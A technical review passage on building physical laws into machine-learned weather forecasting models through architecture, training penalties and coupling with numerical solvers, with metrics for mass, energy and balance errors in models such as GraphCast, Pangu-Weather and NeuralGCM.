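# Adding physics to machine-learned weather forecasts: network design, training losses and coupling with numerical models compared

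## How forecasts are computed, how they are learned, and three ways to add physics

Since the 1960s, weather services have made their forecasts by numerical weather prediction (NWP), in which a computer holds a description of the atmosphere on a grid and solves the equations of physics to calculate how it will change. In 2023, the neural networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, fitted to decades of past weather, matched or beat the leading physics-based model at lead times of up to ten days, according to *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025). Such a network, called a learned forecaster, takes minutes to run and solves no equation of motion. Its forecasts can therefore gain or lose air from one day to the next and still score well. Researchers have tried to fix this by building physical knowledge into the network, adding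 it to the quantity that training minimises, or running the network together with a numerical weather model.

### What a weather model computes

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating forecasts by measuring the current state of the atmosphere and applying the laws that govern its change to step it forward in time. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Erfani, 2026) gives simplified versions of the equations for six quantities: the wind in three directions, temperature, moisture, and the height of each pressure level.

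Four of the equations give rates of change. Two are for horizontal wind, which changes through the transport of momentum by moving air, pressure differences, the Earth's rotation (the Coriolis force) and friction. The other two are for temperature, which changes through transport, compression, expansion and heating, and moisture, which changes through transport, evaporation and condensation. The remaining two equations relate quantities at the same instant. Under conservation of mass, air that converges horizontally must leave upwards or downwards, which determines the vertical wind. Hydrostatic balance relates the spacing of the pressure levels to the temperature of the air between them.

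The computer then advances each quantity $\psi$ by a short step:

$$\psi(t+\Delta t) \approx \psi(t) + \frac{\partial \psi}{\partial t}\,\Delta t$$

The model recalculates the rates of change and steps forward again, typically every few minutes of simulated time. The dynamical core is the part of the program that does this for air motion on the grid. Clouds, turbulence and radiation act at scales too small for the grid or require too much computation to calculate from first principles, so modellers estimate their combined effect from the grid-scale state with simpler formulas called parameterisations. At each step, these formulas use the core's winds, temperatures and moisture to calculate heating, drying and friction, which are returned to the core.

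Finer grids leave less to estimate, but halving the grid spacing takes roughly eight times the computing power, according to *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (Shipway, Bain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's Met Office.

The calculation also needs a starting point, called the analysis. Because observations never cover the whole atmosphere at once, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast from its own model, a process called data assimilation (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). Where observations are sparse, the analysis depends mostly on the model.

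### How a network learns to forecast

A learned forecaster keeps the stepping and replaces the equations. In the notation of Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, one step is

$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t,\, x_{t-\Delta t},\ldots)$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the atmosphere now, $f_\theta$ is the network, and $\theta$ stands for its millions of adjustable weights. The step $\Delta t$ is usually six hours and sometimes twelve. During training, the computer gives the network a past state, compares its output with what the atmosphere did six hours later, and nudges the weights to shrink the difference. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input. Ten days takes forty passes.

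The version of GraphCast that Subich and colleagues worked with predicts six variables at each of 13 levels, plus five at the surface, on a quarter-degree grid, or about 86 million numbers per step. GraphCast's makers trained it on data from 1979 to 2017. Because small errors feed back into later steps, they finished training it on chains of up to twelve steps, so that the weights were also adjusted for forecasts up to three days ahead.

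According to Erfani, a numerical model derives vertical wind and pressure-level heights from the other variables, so the two instantaneous laws hold by design. Learned models typically predict all the variables in parallel, including horizontal and vertical wind, so only patterns learned from the data keep the two winds consistent.

### The physics already in the data

The training data nearly always come from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather, made by running a physics model and data assimilation over decades of archived observations. ERA5 has a grid of about 30 km and is consistent from 1979 onwards. ECMWF has begun work on its successor, ERA6, and expects the first data towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

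So the "past weather" from which these networks learn is partly the output of a weather model. In ERA5, wind and pressure are already consistent with each other, and moisture responds to rising air in roughly the right way, because a physics model helped produce the data. A network that imitates ERA5 closely will also imitate those relationships, without being given any physical laws. Shipway and colleagues remark that most machine-learned models are already, in this indirect sense, blends of data science and physics.

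Most learned forecasters still depend on physics-based models after training, because they start each forecast from a physics-based analysis. ECMWF's learned forecaster, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), starts from the analysis produced with its physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF prepared a new version of the IFS, the old AIFS made errors in near-surface temperature up to 20% larger if it started from the new analysis. ECMWF had to tune the network again. It is also testing a prototype that learns from observations alone and needs no analysis.

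A network trained on reanalysis learns the data's flaws along with its physics. Beucler and colleagues link the difficulty machine-learned models have in forecasting hurricane intensity to errors in the intensities recorded in ERA5. They also cite evidence that small disturbances, which grow quickly in the real atmosphere, may hardly grow in a network trained on reanalysis. Nor is the learned physics guaranteed to hold, because the network learned patterns from the training years, and only as precisely as helped its score.

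### Why squared error blurs a forecast

That score is usually the mean squared error, which has a known side effect. Suppose a storm of strength 1 is certain to hit one of two neighbouring grid cells, A or B. Each is equally likely, and which one it hits cannot be predicted from today's weather. The table gives the squared error, summed over both cells, for four possible forecasts.

| Forecast for A and B | Error if the storm hits A | Error if it hits B | Average |
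|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ and ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two grid cells. A forecast that puts it in the wrong cell is penalized twice, once for missing the storm and once for predicting a storm where none occurred. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Because of it, putting the storm in one cell scores no better on average than forecasting no storm at all. Forecasting half a storm in each cell scores best, even though that outcome cannot happen. In general, squared error is lowest at the average of all the outcomes that remain possible, so training drives the network towards that average.

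Subich and colleagues work out how much detail this costs. Let the true value vary with a standard deviation of 1, let the forecast vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the two have correlation $\rho$. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho$$

and it is smallest when $\sigma = \rho$. If the forecast can reach a correlation of only 0.5, keeping the full natural variation gives an error of 1, while halving the variation brings it down to 0.75. The same sum applies separately to every length scale in the forecast. Continent-sized patterns stay predictable for days and keep their strength; small features lose their predictability first and fade. For GraphCast, Subich and colleagues put the effective resolution, the smallest scale at which a forecast keeps a realistic amount of variability, at 1,250 km, on a grid with cells of less than 30 km. Its forecast of winter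 storm Eunice, made three and a half days before the storm of February 2022, was too smooth and too weak.

Blurring a forecast can break some physical laws without affecting others. Averaging two atmospheres that hold the same mass of air gives one with the same mass. But averaging a 20 m/s wind from the west with a 20 m/s wind from the east gives calm air, with no kinetic energy. Still, Beucler and colleagues count smoothness among the reasons learned forecast models stay stable over many steps and predict large-scale patterns so well.

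### Scores and ensembles

The most common measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. On a latitude–longitude grid, researchers weight each cell by the cosine of its latitude, because the cells shrink towards the poles. RMSE has the same units as the variable, such as degrees or metres per second. The blurring described above lowers RMSE, so a network trained to minimise squared error has an advantage when forecasts are scored this way.

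The anomaly correlation is the correlation between the forecast and actual departures from the long-term average for the date and place. Subtracting that average removes what could be predicted from the date and place alone. A value of 1 means that the two sets of departures form the same pattern, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Halving every forecast departure leaves the score unchanged, so it is no better than RMSE at detecting storms that are forecast too weak.

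An ensemble deals with uncertainty in a different way, by making many forecasts. Traditionally, a centre runs its physics model repeatedly from slightly different starting states, and often perturbs the parameterisations too. In the two-cell example, half of the members would show a full storm in A and half a full storm in B. Each member is a possible atmosphere, and the spread between members shows the doubt. Learned ensembles get their variety by feeding random numbers to the network. Some of them train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for one variable at one place is

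$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

with $X$ and $X'$ two independent draws from the forecast and $y$ the outcome. The first term rewards members that land near the truth, and the second gives credit for spread, so piling all members onto one average no longer pays. Beucler and colleagues add a caution: developers often apply the score to each variable and place separately, and then a good result does not guarantee that the wind in a member fits its pressure.

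### One law, three routes

The mass of dry air is a convenient test case. Water constantly enters and leaves the atmosphere, but the total mass of the remaining air hardly changes, and its weight contributes to the surface pressure. If dry air should exert a global average surface pressure of 983 hPa (hectopascals) and a learned model's next step gives 984, the forecast has wrongly increased the mass of dry air.

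The simplest fix is to correct the network's output. A final layer multiplies the dry-air pressure everywhere by 983/984 to make the total right, and makes the equivalent correction at every other step. This is a hard constraint, a rule that the output satisfies by construction, up to rounding error. It corrects the total but not the distribution of air. If the surplus air was entirely over the Pacific, rescaling also takes about 1 hPa off the pressure over Europe, where the forecast may have been correct. Rescaling is an example of an architectural prior, which is any physical knowledge built into a network's structure, inputs or output layers. Many architectural priors provide no guarantees about the output. For example, a network whose structure accounts for the roundness of the Earth can learn some patterns more easily but can still lose air.

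Alternatively, a developer leaves the network alone and changes the training loss, adding a penalty for the drift $d$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{forecast error} + \lambda\, d^2$$

This is a soft constraint. Suppose the forecast error, measured as $(d-1)^2$, is lowest at a drift of 1 hPa. Then the combined loss is lowest at $d = 1/(1+\lambda)$. A weight of 9 leaves a drift of 0.1 hPa, a weight of 99 leaves 0.01 hPa, and no finite weight removes it entirely. *Fundamentals of Regression* (2025) notes that penalties in general lead to a compromise, even when the weight is well chosen. The penalty also acts only during training, so nothing corrects a drift when the model makes a forecast. However, a penalty is easy to add and can cover quantities for which no simple correction exists. *PINN-Cast* (2026), for instance, adds penalties based on kinetic energy and on the transport of heat by the wind,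 and acknowledges that they enforce no strict law.

The remaining option is hybrid coupling, in which a physics solver calculates how air mass moves. The solver divides the atmosphere into boxes, calculates how much air crosses each wall, and takes from one box exactly what it adds to the next, so the total mass cannot change. Solvers that work differently can let the total drift and then need a separate correction. Shipway and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. In one, the network and solver exchange information at every step, and the network may, for example, replace the cloud formulas. In the other, information flows only from the network to the solver. A learned forecast, finished beforehand, pulls the solver's large-scale wind and temperature towards its own values, while the solver calculates everything else.

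A physics solver can guarantee conservation only in the part of the calculation it performs. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) describes networks that replaced the convection formula, which handles rising columns of warm, moist air, inside the climate model ICON. The conventional formula conserved heat content (enthalpy) exactly. A network on its own had the largest imbalances, even though a physics solver computed the rest of the model. Networks trained with conservation penalties had intermediate imbalances, but they also mixed in some output from the conventional formula, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the penalties alone.

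*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) applies the same three-way split beyond meteorology, to any network that predicts how a physical scene will unfold. It ranks penalties, architecture and coupling, in that order, by how much structure each imposes.

### What weather services run now

Shipway and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that most operational forecasts still come from physics-based models alone, and weather services are still building such models. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) brought a new regional one into service in early November, according to CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026). Learned systems run alongside the physics-based ones. ECMWF says it has issued forecasts from its learned AIFS since February 2025 and from an AIFS ensemble since July 2025, to complement its physics-based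 IFS. The AIFS already has some hard constraints, such as simple bounds that rule out negative rainfall.

NOAA runs a learned global model, a learned ensemble, and a third system that pools learned and physics-based ensemble members. NOAA calls the pooled system "hybrid", though combining finished forecasts adds no physics to any network. The Met Office relies on a physics-based model while it develops a learned one. Canada has gone furthest with coupling. A system in which a learned forecast steers a physics model became operational there in May 2026, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026).

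### How to compare the routes

This report judges the three approaches by control, accuracy and physical consistency. Control is how far a developer can choose which physical law holds and how strictly. Accuracy is measured by RMSE and similar metrics. Physical consistency is how closely a forecast follows conservation laws, the balances between variables and the natural distribution of energy across scales, and it needs separate metrics. Accuracy and physical consistency do not always improve together. When ECMWF upgraded the AIFS in 2026, its forecasts produced a properly shaped Hadley circulation, the large-scale overturning of tropical air, for the first time, but Clare and colleagues report that this did not directly improve the verification scores.

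Beucler and colleagues note that learned forecasters can do worse than physics models on record-breaking extremes. A warmer climate will also bring conditions that no archive contains. Rescaling a network's output conserves the mass of air in any climate, because the arithmetic does not depend on the weather. A penalty in the training loss shapes the network only on the weather in its training set. A solver's equations still hold in a new climate, but the formulas or networks attached to it may not. A forecast that conserves mass can still put a storm in the wrong place, so only tests can show whether any of these methods makes unfamiliar weather easier to predict.

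## Measuring which physical laws a learned forecast breaks

Standard accuracy scores are a poor guide to physical errors. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) compared RMSE with eight physical measures, using Pangu-Weather's forecasts for every day of 2020. Daily differences in RMSE accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in any physical measure, and usually less than a tenth.

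### Drift in mass, water and energy

Dry air is the easiest quantity to check. Surface pressure divided by gravity gives the mass of air above each square metre, and subtracting the water vapour leaves the dry air. The global total is

$$M_d(t)=\sum_i A_i\left(\frac{p_{s,i}}{g}-W_i\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the area of grid cell $i$, $p_{s,i}$ its surface pressure and $W_i$ the water vapour above each square metre. Kasteleyn and colleagues fit a straight line to this total over the length of the forecast. The drift is the slope of the line, $m_d$, as a percentage of the starting mass:

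$$\delta_d = 100\,\frac{m_d}{M_d(0)}$$

It should be zero. Water and energy are harder, because evaporation, rain, sunlight and heat lost to space really do change the totals. For these, the measure compares the forecast's trend with the trend in ERA5 over the same days. For water,

$$\delta_w = 100\left(\frac{m_w}{M_w(0)}-\frac{m_w^{\text{ERA5}}}{M_w^{\text{ERA5}}(0)}\right)$$

The energy drift has the same form, with water mass replaced by total energy:

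$$\mathcal{E}=\frac{1}{g}\sum_i A_i\int_0^{p_{s,i}}\left(c_pT+\Phi_s+L_vq+\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)\right)dp$$

The first two terms cover heat and gravitational energy ($\Phi_s$ depends on the height of the ground), the third covers the heat that water vapour will release when it condenses, and the last is the energy of the wind. Drifts in energy look tiny as percentages because the total is so large, roughly 2.6 billion joules above each square metre. Pangu-Weather loses 0.0175% a day relative to ERA5, which is about 5 watts per square metre. This is more than the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, about 4 watts per square metre.

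ERA5 is an imperfect standard here because it does not close its own budgets. When data assimilation corrects it towards observations, the correction can add or remove air, water or heat without any physical process. A water or energy drift of zero therefore means the forecast follows ERA5's trend, including any artificial part of it. The test also checks only totals. The archive of forecasts lacks rainfall and evaporation for some models, so a forecast with double the correct amount of both could still pass.

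### Energy at each length scale

The kinetic energy spectrum shows how much wind energy a forecast holds at each scale. A mathematical transform splits the wind over the globe into waves. Wavenumber $k$ is roughly the number of waves that fit around the Earth, so the wavelength is about 40,000 km divided by $k$. The energy at that scale is

$$E(k)=\tfrac12\sum_{m=-k}^{k}\left(|\hat u_{k,m}|^2+|\hat v_{k,m}|^2\right)$$

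where $\hat u_{k,m}$ and $\hat v_{k,m}$ are the strengths of the individual waves in the eastward and northward wind. Dividing by the same quantity in ERA5 gives a retention ratio, $R(k)$. Kasteleyn and colleagues define effective resolution as the wavelength at which $R(k)$ drops below one half for five wavenumbers in a row.

The measured value depends strongly on the choice of one half as the threshold. In a sensitivity test, GraphCast's effective resolution after ten days was about 700 km with a threshold of 30%, 1,250 km with 50% and 6,700 km with 90%.

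A threshold of this kind also detects only missing energy. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ten learned models, reports this problem with a model called FengWu. By day 15 its forecasts had degraded so much that surplus energy kept the ratio above one half at every scale. FengWu therefore got a perfect effective resolution, but it scored 0.08 out of 1 on a measure that penalises surpluses as well as deficits. Kasteleyn and colleagues also include a two-sided measure, the spectral residual, which is the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of the two spectra.

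### Balance between wind, pressure and temperature

Outside the tropics, large-scale wind blows roughly along lines of equal height on a pressure surface, at a speed set by the slope of that surface. This is geostrophic balance:

$$u_g=-\frac{g}{f}\frac{\partial z}{\partial y},\qquad v_g=\frac{g}{f}\frac{\partial z}{\partial x},\qquad f=2\Omega\sin\phi$$

Here $z$ is the height of the pressure surface, $x$ and $y$ point east and north, $\Omega$ is the Earth's rotation rate and $\phi$ is latitude. Suppose that at 45°N the surface drops by 60 m over 500 km towards the north. There $f$ is $1.03\times10^{-4}$ per second, so the wind should come from the west at

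$$u_g=\frac{9.81\times 60}{1.03\times10^{-4}\times 500{,}000}\approx 11.4\ \text{m/s}$$

Suppose the forecast wind at that point is 9 m/s from the west plus 3 m/s from the south. It differs from the geostrophic wind by 2.4 m/s in one direction and 3 m/s in the other, which combine to a vector difference of 3.8 m/s. Meteorologists call this difference the ageostrophic wind.

A departure of that size is not necessarily an error, because real air also departs from balance when it speeds up into a jet stream or curves tightly around a low. These departures accompany the rising motion that produces rain. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore compute the root-mean-square departure over the globe, excluding the belt within 10° of the equator, and subtract the same figure for ERA5. A positive result means the forecast is less balanced than ERA5, and a negative result means it is too balanced.

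Hydrostatic balance, which links the spacing of pressure levels to the temperature between them, gets the same treatment. The residual for the layer from 850 to 500 hPa is

$$\epsilon_h=\left|(\Phi_{500}-\Phi_{850})-R_d\,\bar T_v\ln\frac{850}{500}\right|$$

where $\Phi$ is height times gravity, $R_d$ the gas constant for dry air and $\bar T_v$ the layer's mean temperature, adjusted for moisture. One degree of temperature is worth about 152 m²/s², or 15.5 m of thickness. Even a perfectly hydrostatic atmosphere leaves a residual, because the calculation estimates a layer's temperature from a few levels. For daily ERA5 states, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, found a global figure of 83 to 145 m²/s² across twelve layers.

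### Five models under the same tests

PhysMetrics.Weather, by Kasteleyn and colleagues, applies these measures to archived ten-day forecasts from five models, one per model from each of the 366 days of 2020. HRES is ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, produced by the physics-based IFS. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi are purely learned, and NeuralGCM runs neural networks inside a physics solver. The table gives the results at day ten, with ERA5 as the reference.

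| Measure | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-air drift (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | no data | −0.0001 |
| Water drift (% per day) | −0.101 | −0.270 | +0.185 | no data | +0.018 |
| Energy drift (% per day) | −0.0101 | −0.0175 | −0.0023 | no data | +0.0029 |
| Effective resolution (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 | 315 |
| Spectral residual | 0.67 | 2.01 | 2.37 | 2.55 | 0.32 |
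| Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | +0.17 | +1.76 | +2.08 | +28.79 | −0.50 |
| Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) | −1.7 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −33.6 | −11.9 |

Over ten days, GraphCast loses enough dry air to lower global surface pressure by about 0.3 hPa. Its water content rises by nearly 2% relative to ERA5, while Pangu-Weather's falls by almost 3%. HRES solves the physical equations, yet its energy drifts more than four times as fast as GraphCast's. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to weather services tuning such models for short-range accuracy.

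The effective resolutions of HRES (112 km) and NeuralGCM (315 km) are the smallest wavelengths the test can measure on their grids, so neither model lost half its energy at any scale it resolves. But NeuralGCM's grid is much coarser, and Pangu-Weather still had a finer effective resolution, 269 km, twelve hours into the forecast.

FuXi has the most unusual results of the five models. It has too little energy at medium scales and too much at the finest scales, where the excess may be noise from one grid point to the next. By day ten its wind and pressure fields are largely out of balance with each other, yet its hydrostatic residual is the lowest of the five.

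### Good scores with bad causes

Blurring probably explains much of that last row. Every learned model is closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5 is, which Kasteleyn and colleagues interpret as a sign of smoothing. The mathematics supports this interpretation, because both balance equations are linear apart from a small moisture term. Averaging several possible atmospheres therefore preserves any balance they share and cancels opposite departures from it. A network that averages over possible outcomes, as training on squared error encourages, will tend to look better balanced than any real atmosphere, so rewarding low imbalance would also reward blur.

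NeuralGCM's near-zero dry-air drift is almost entirely a measurement of ERA5. The archive holds no surface pressure for NeuralGCM, so Kasteleyn and colleagues substituted ERA5's. In the formula for $M_d$, surface pressure gives the total mass of the air, and the model supplies only the water vapour to subtract, about a quarter of one per cent of that total. They tested the substitution on HRES, where it barely changed the ten-day drift (from +0.0003% to +0.0002% a day). However, HRES hardly drifts, so the test cannot show what the substitution would hide in a model that does. The water and energy scores are more reliable, because they use surface pressure only to mark the bottom of the column.

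Changing the reference data can reverse a ranking. Measured against ERA5, the spectral residual is 0.32 for NeuralGCM and 0.67 for HRES, where lower is better. Measured against the IFS's own analysis, it is 0.35 for NeuralGCM and 0.15 for HRES. ERA5 comes from an older version of the IFS on a coarser grid and has less fine-scale energy, so HRES scores worse against it for detail that the newer analysis also contains. A network trained on ERA5 benefits from being measured against it. Changing the reference hardly affects the ten-day conservation drifts.

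Short forecasts are less reliable for judging drift. Some models output only sea-level pressure, so Kasteleyn and colleagues estimated surface pressure from it using a standard temperature profile. When they applied the same method to HRES, its apparent dry-air drift at twelve hours rose from +0.0004% to +0.0144% a day, larger than any model's twelve-hour score in the main results. By day ten the two methods agreed.

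### Newer and probabilistic models

The learned models in the table date from 2022 to 2024. Kasteleyn and colleagues leave ensembles to a future version of their framework. Other groups have tested newer models, but they used different measures and dates, so their numbers cannot be added directly to the table.

Garg and colleagues ran ten models from 30 start dates, including ECMWF's AIFS and its ensemble version AIFS-ENS, Microsoft's Aurora, and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and Atlas. They scored the forecasts from 0 to 1 on geostrophic balance, hydrostatic balance, the link between temperature gradients and the change of wind with height, and the rule that large-scale flow should rotate much more than it spreads out or converges, then averaged the four scores. A higher average is no better, because ERA5 scores about 0.55. FuXi's average falls from 0.61 on day one to 0.34 by day 15, so it matches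 ERA5's at some point without the forecast being especially realistic then.

The four component scores are more useful than their average. All the models score about 0.9 on hydrostatic balance, but AIFS-ENS scores only 0.11 on the last component. Garg and colleagues suspect that the cause is the random noise the network uses to make its ensemble members differ. Atlas keeps a realistic energy spectrum to day 15, but its balance score drops to 0.40. By then, each field has the right amount of detail, but the details of one field no longer fit those of another.

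Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared how energy moves between scales in 50-member ensembles from FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS, Google DeepMind's GenCast and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM, and in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In the upper air, small eddies tend to pass energy to larger ones. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, but their small-scale energy held steady or built up over several days. In the physics-based ensemble and NeuralGCM it declined, as expected. However, NeuralGCM had too little energy at wavelengths below about 570 km.

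This evidence comes from a single start date in June 2021. The learned models also started from ERA5, while the physics-based ensemble started from its own perturbed states, so part of the decline in the ensemble may be due to noise in those states fading.

The physical errors a test finds can depend on which atmospheric layer it checks and for how long. Wang and colleagues ran FourCastNet 3 for up to two years in 20 runs started in 2021. All 20 eventually produced values that grew without limit. In each run, hydrostatic imbalance had passed a fixed threshold, just above the highest value in ERA5, at least 58 days earlier. The imbalance grew mostly between 100 and 50 hPa over the tropics. PhysMetrics.Weather would have missed this growth because it checks a lower layer, from 850 to 500 hPa, and covers only ten days.

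### Whether networks learn physics from the data

These faults leave open whether a network with no built-in physics has learned any. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested this by giving Pangu-Weather situations unlike its training data. They started from a long-term average atmosphere, subtracted the network's drift at each step to keep this average constant, and then added a local disturbance. They expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, since nothing in training prevented it.

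The hardest of the four tests lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 m in one region and left the wind and everything else unchanged. After one hour, air was moving into the low at about 5 m/s. After three hours it had reached 10 m/s and was turning clockwise, as the Coriolis force requires in the northern hemisphere. By six hours it blew nearly along the height contours, and the low had filled to a depth of 58 m. The network was not given the equation for geostrophic balance, but it produced the balance and a plausible path towards it.

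In another test, weak lows over the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they started deeper than about 5 hPa. A strong low died away when the humidity was set to zero.

Hakim and Masanam describe the agreement as qualitative, and did not run the same cases through a physics model. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) made that comparison for ordinary forecasts by the same network, Pangu-Weather. The network's ageostrophic wind was too weak, and weakened further relative to the geostrophic wind as the forecast went on. The part of the flow that converges or spreads out also weakened. Since converging air has to rise or sink, Bonavita used this part of the flow to calculate the vertical motion, which was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts run at ERA5's resolution. The physics-based forecasts kept the ratio of converging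 to rotating flow close to ERA5's, so a coarse grid cannot explain the difference. The wind-balance and vertical-motion figures come from only a few days in September 2023.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hakim and Masanam tested whether Pangu-Weather produces the right responses in the right order, while Bonavita examined how strong its simulated motions are. The model evidently can produce the converging flow of air into a low, but it produces too little of it in daily forecasts. The idealised tests also used disturbances at least a thousand kilometres across, whereas Bonavita found that energy was missing at wavelengths below 500 to 700 km.

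Bonavita's result is harder to reconcile with the table above, where Pangu-Weather departs from geostrophic balance more than ERA5 does, but the methods differ. The table gives root-mean-square figures, which give most weight to the largest departures, whereas Bonavita averaged the wind speeds. Kasteleyn and colleagues also include latitudes down to 10°, where $f$ is small and any roughness in the height field implies a large wind, while Bonavita stopped at 20°.

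The other main argument against the networks is that errors grow unrealistically in them. In the real atmosphere, a tiny disturbance grows fastest at the scale of thunderstorms and then spreads to larger scales. The smaller it starts, the faster it grows, so shrinking the initial errors ever further brings little benefit. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather lacks it: small disturbances grew slowly, at the same rate whatever their size. Their 2026 follow-up found the same problem in networks of very different designs and in NeuralGCM, so including a physics solver does not fix it by itself.

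In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data. They trained twelve identical networks on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step showed rapid error growth much like the true system's, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger than the first group's. On this account, the butterfly effect is missing and the scores are good because the network learns the average influence of small scales without their errors.

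The effect also appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes as four separate networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network has useful skill for 9.3 days but no butterfly effect, while the one-hour network has something like a butterfly effect but useful skill for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the first because the one-hour network needs 24 times as many passes to cover a day, which gives it more chances to accumulate error. It also generates more fine-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call its error growth the real butterfly effect.

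They also trained a network to run the weather backwards. It had useful skill 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forward network. Solving the equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy information. The network has evidently learned a smoother and more reversible system than the atmosphere. That may do little harm to a single ten-day forecast of large-scale weather, but it matters more for an ensemble, whose spread should reflect how quickly errors grow.

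### A regional model in a severe storm

Most of this evidence concerns global models with grid cells about 30 km wide. Bris, from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, has a 2.5 km grid over northern Europe and a coarser one elsewhere. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) compares Bris with a physics-based model of the same grid spacing for storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023.

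Bris did well on the usual scores. Its six-hour forecast placed the storm's centre within 17 km, compared with 14 km for the physics-based model, and its RMSE for wind was lower. But it underestimated the strongest wind, at 23.5 m/s compared with 26.4 m/s in the analysis.

The balances were much worse. Departures from geostrophic balance were well above those in the physics-based forecast and the analysis, and grew with lead time. Horizontal convergence was no longer consistent with the change of vertical motion with height, though conservation of mass ties the two together. The cause was faint noise at the scale of the grid. As the earlier worked example shows, a 1 m error in height changes the geostrophic wind by 0.2 m/s over 500 km, but by 19 m/s between points 5 km apart.

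When Pasquini and colleagues averaged each point over a square of 13 by 13 cells, about 32 km across, most of the imbalance disappeared. To check the storm's core, they added centrifugal force to the balance and fitted a smooth curve to the heights. In that check, Bris's departures from balance were mostly within 5 m/s, while the physics-based model's reached 15 m/s. The same forecasts can therefore look badly unbalanced or too well balanced depending on whether they are smoothed first, so developers need to run the diagnosis with and without smoothing. A forecast can also be both blurred and noisy. Bris had too little wind energy at wavelengths of 30 to 300 km, which indicates blur, and too much below 20 km, which indicates noise.

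Pasquini and colleagues studied only one storm, which cannot show how common the problem is, and tested only the deterministic version of Bris. They do not know what causes the noise. One possible cause is the training data, which consisted of 43 years at 31 km but only 3.3 years at 2.5 km. Another is the network's internal mesh, which does not preserve the regular spacing assumed when calculating horizontal gradients.

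## Building geometry and air motion into the network

Like Bris with its irregular mesh, every global network has to deal with geometry, because weather archives store data for a round Earth on a flat latitude-longitude grid. Designers can build the sphere into the network's structure, as well as the fact that wind carries weather from place to place. Neither of these architectural priors constrains the total of any quantity in the output.

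### Fitting a network to a sphere

On a quarter-degree grid, cells are 28 km wide at the equator, 14 km at 60° latitude and about 120 m in the last row before each pole. The row at the pole holds 1,440 values for a single point. A network designed for photographs slides one filter over the whole map, so a filter three cells wide covers 83 km at the equator and less than 400 m beside the pole. It also treats the left and right edges of the map as unconnected, although they meet on the globe.

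Some designers keep the latitude-longitude grid but change how the network treats its edges. *Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in PARADIS, a learned forecaster from Canada's weather service. The network joins the grid's left and right edges, and a feature that crosses a pole re-enters the grid shifted by 180° of longitude. The network also averages the values along each polar row so that each pole has a single value.

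Other designers do the main calculation on a more evenly spaced set of points. They start with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, split each triangle into four, push the new corners out to the sphere and repeat. After $n$ rounds the mesh has $10\times4^n+2$ points. Six rounds give 40,962 points, about 120 km apart everywhere. Each point updates its values from those of its neighbours, the points joined to it by an edge. With only these short edges, information would need about nine updates to travel 1,000 km, so GraphCast also keeps the longer edges of the coarser meshes, which are up to about 7,000 km long.

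A third approach replaces points with waves. Any field on a sphere is a sum of spherical harmonics, the wave patterns behind the energy spectra of the previous section:

$$f=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\sum_{m=-\ell}^{\ell} a_\ell^m\,Y_\ell^m$$

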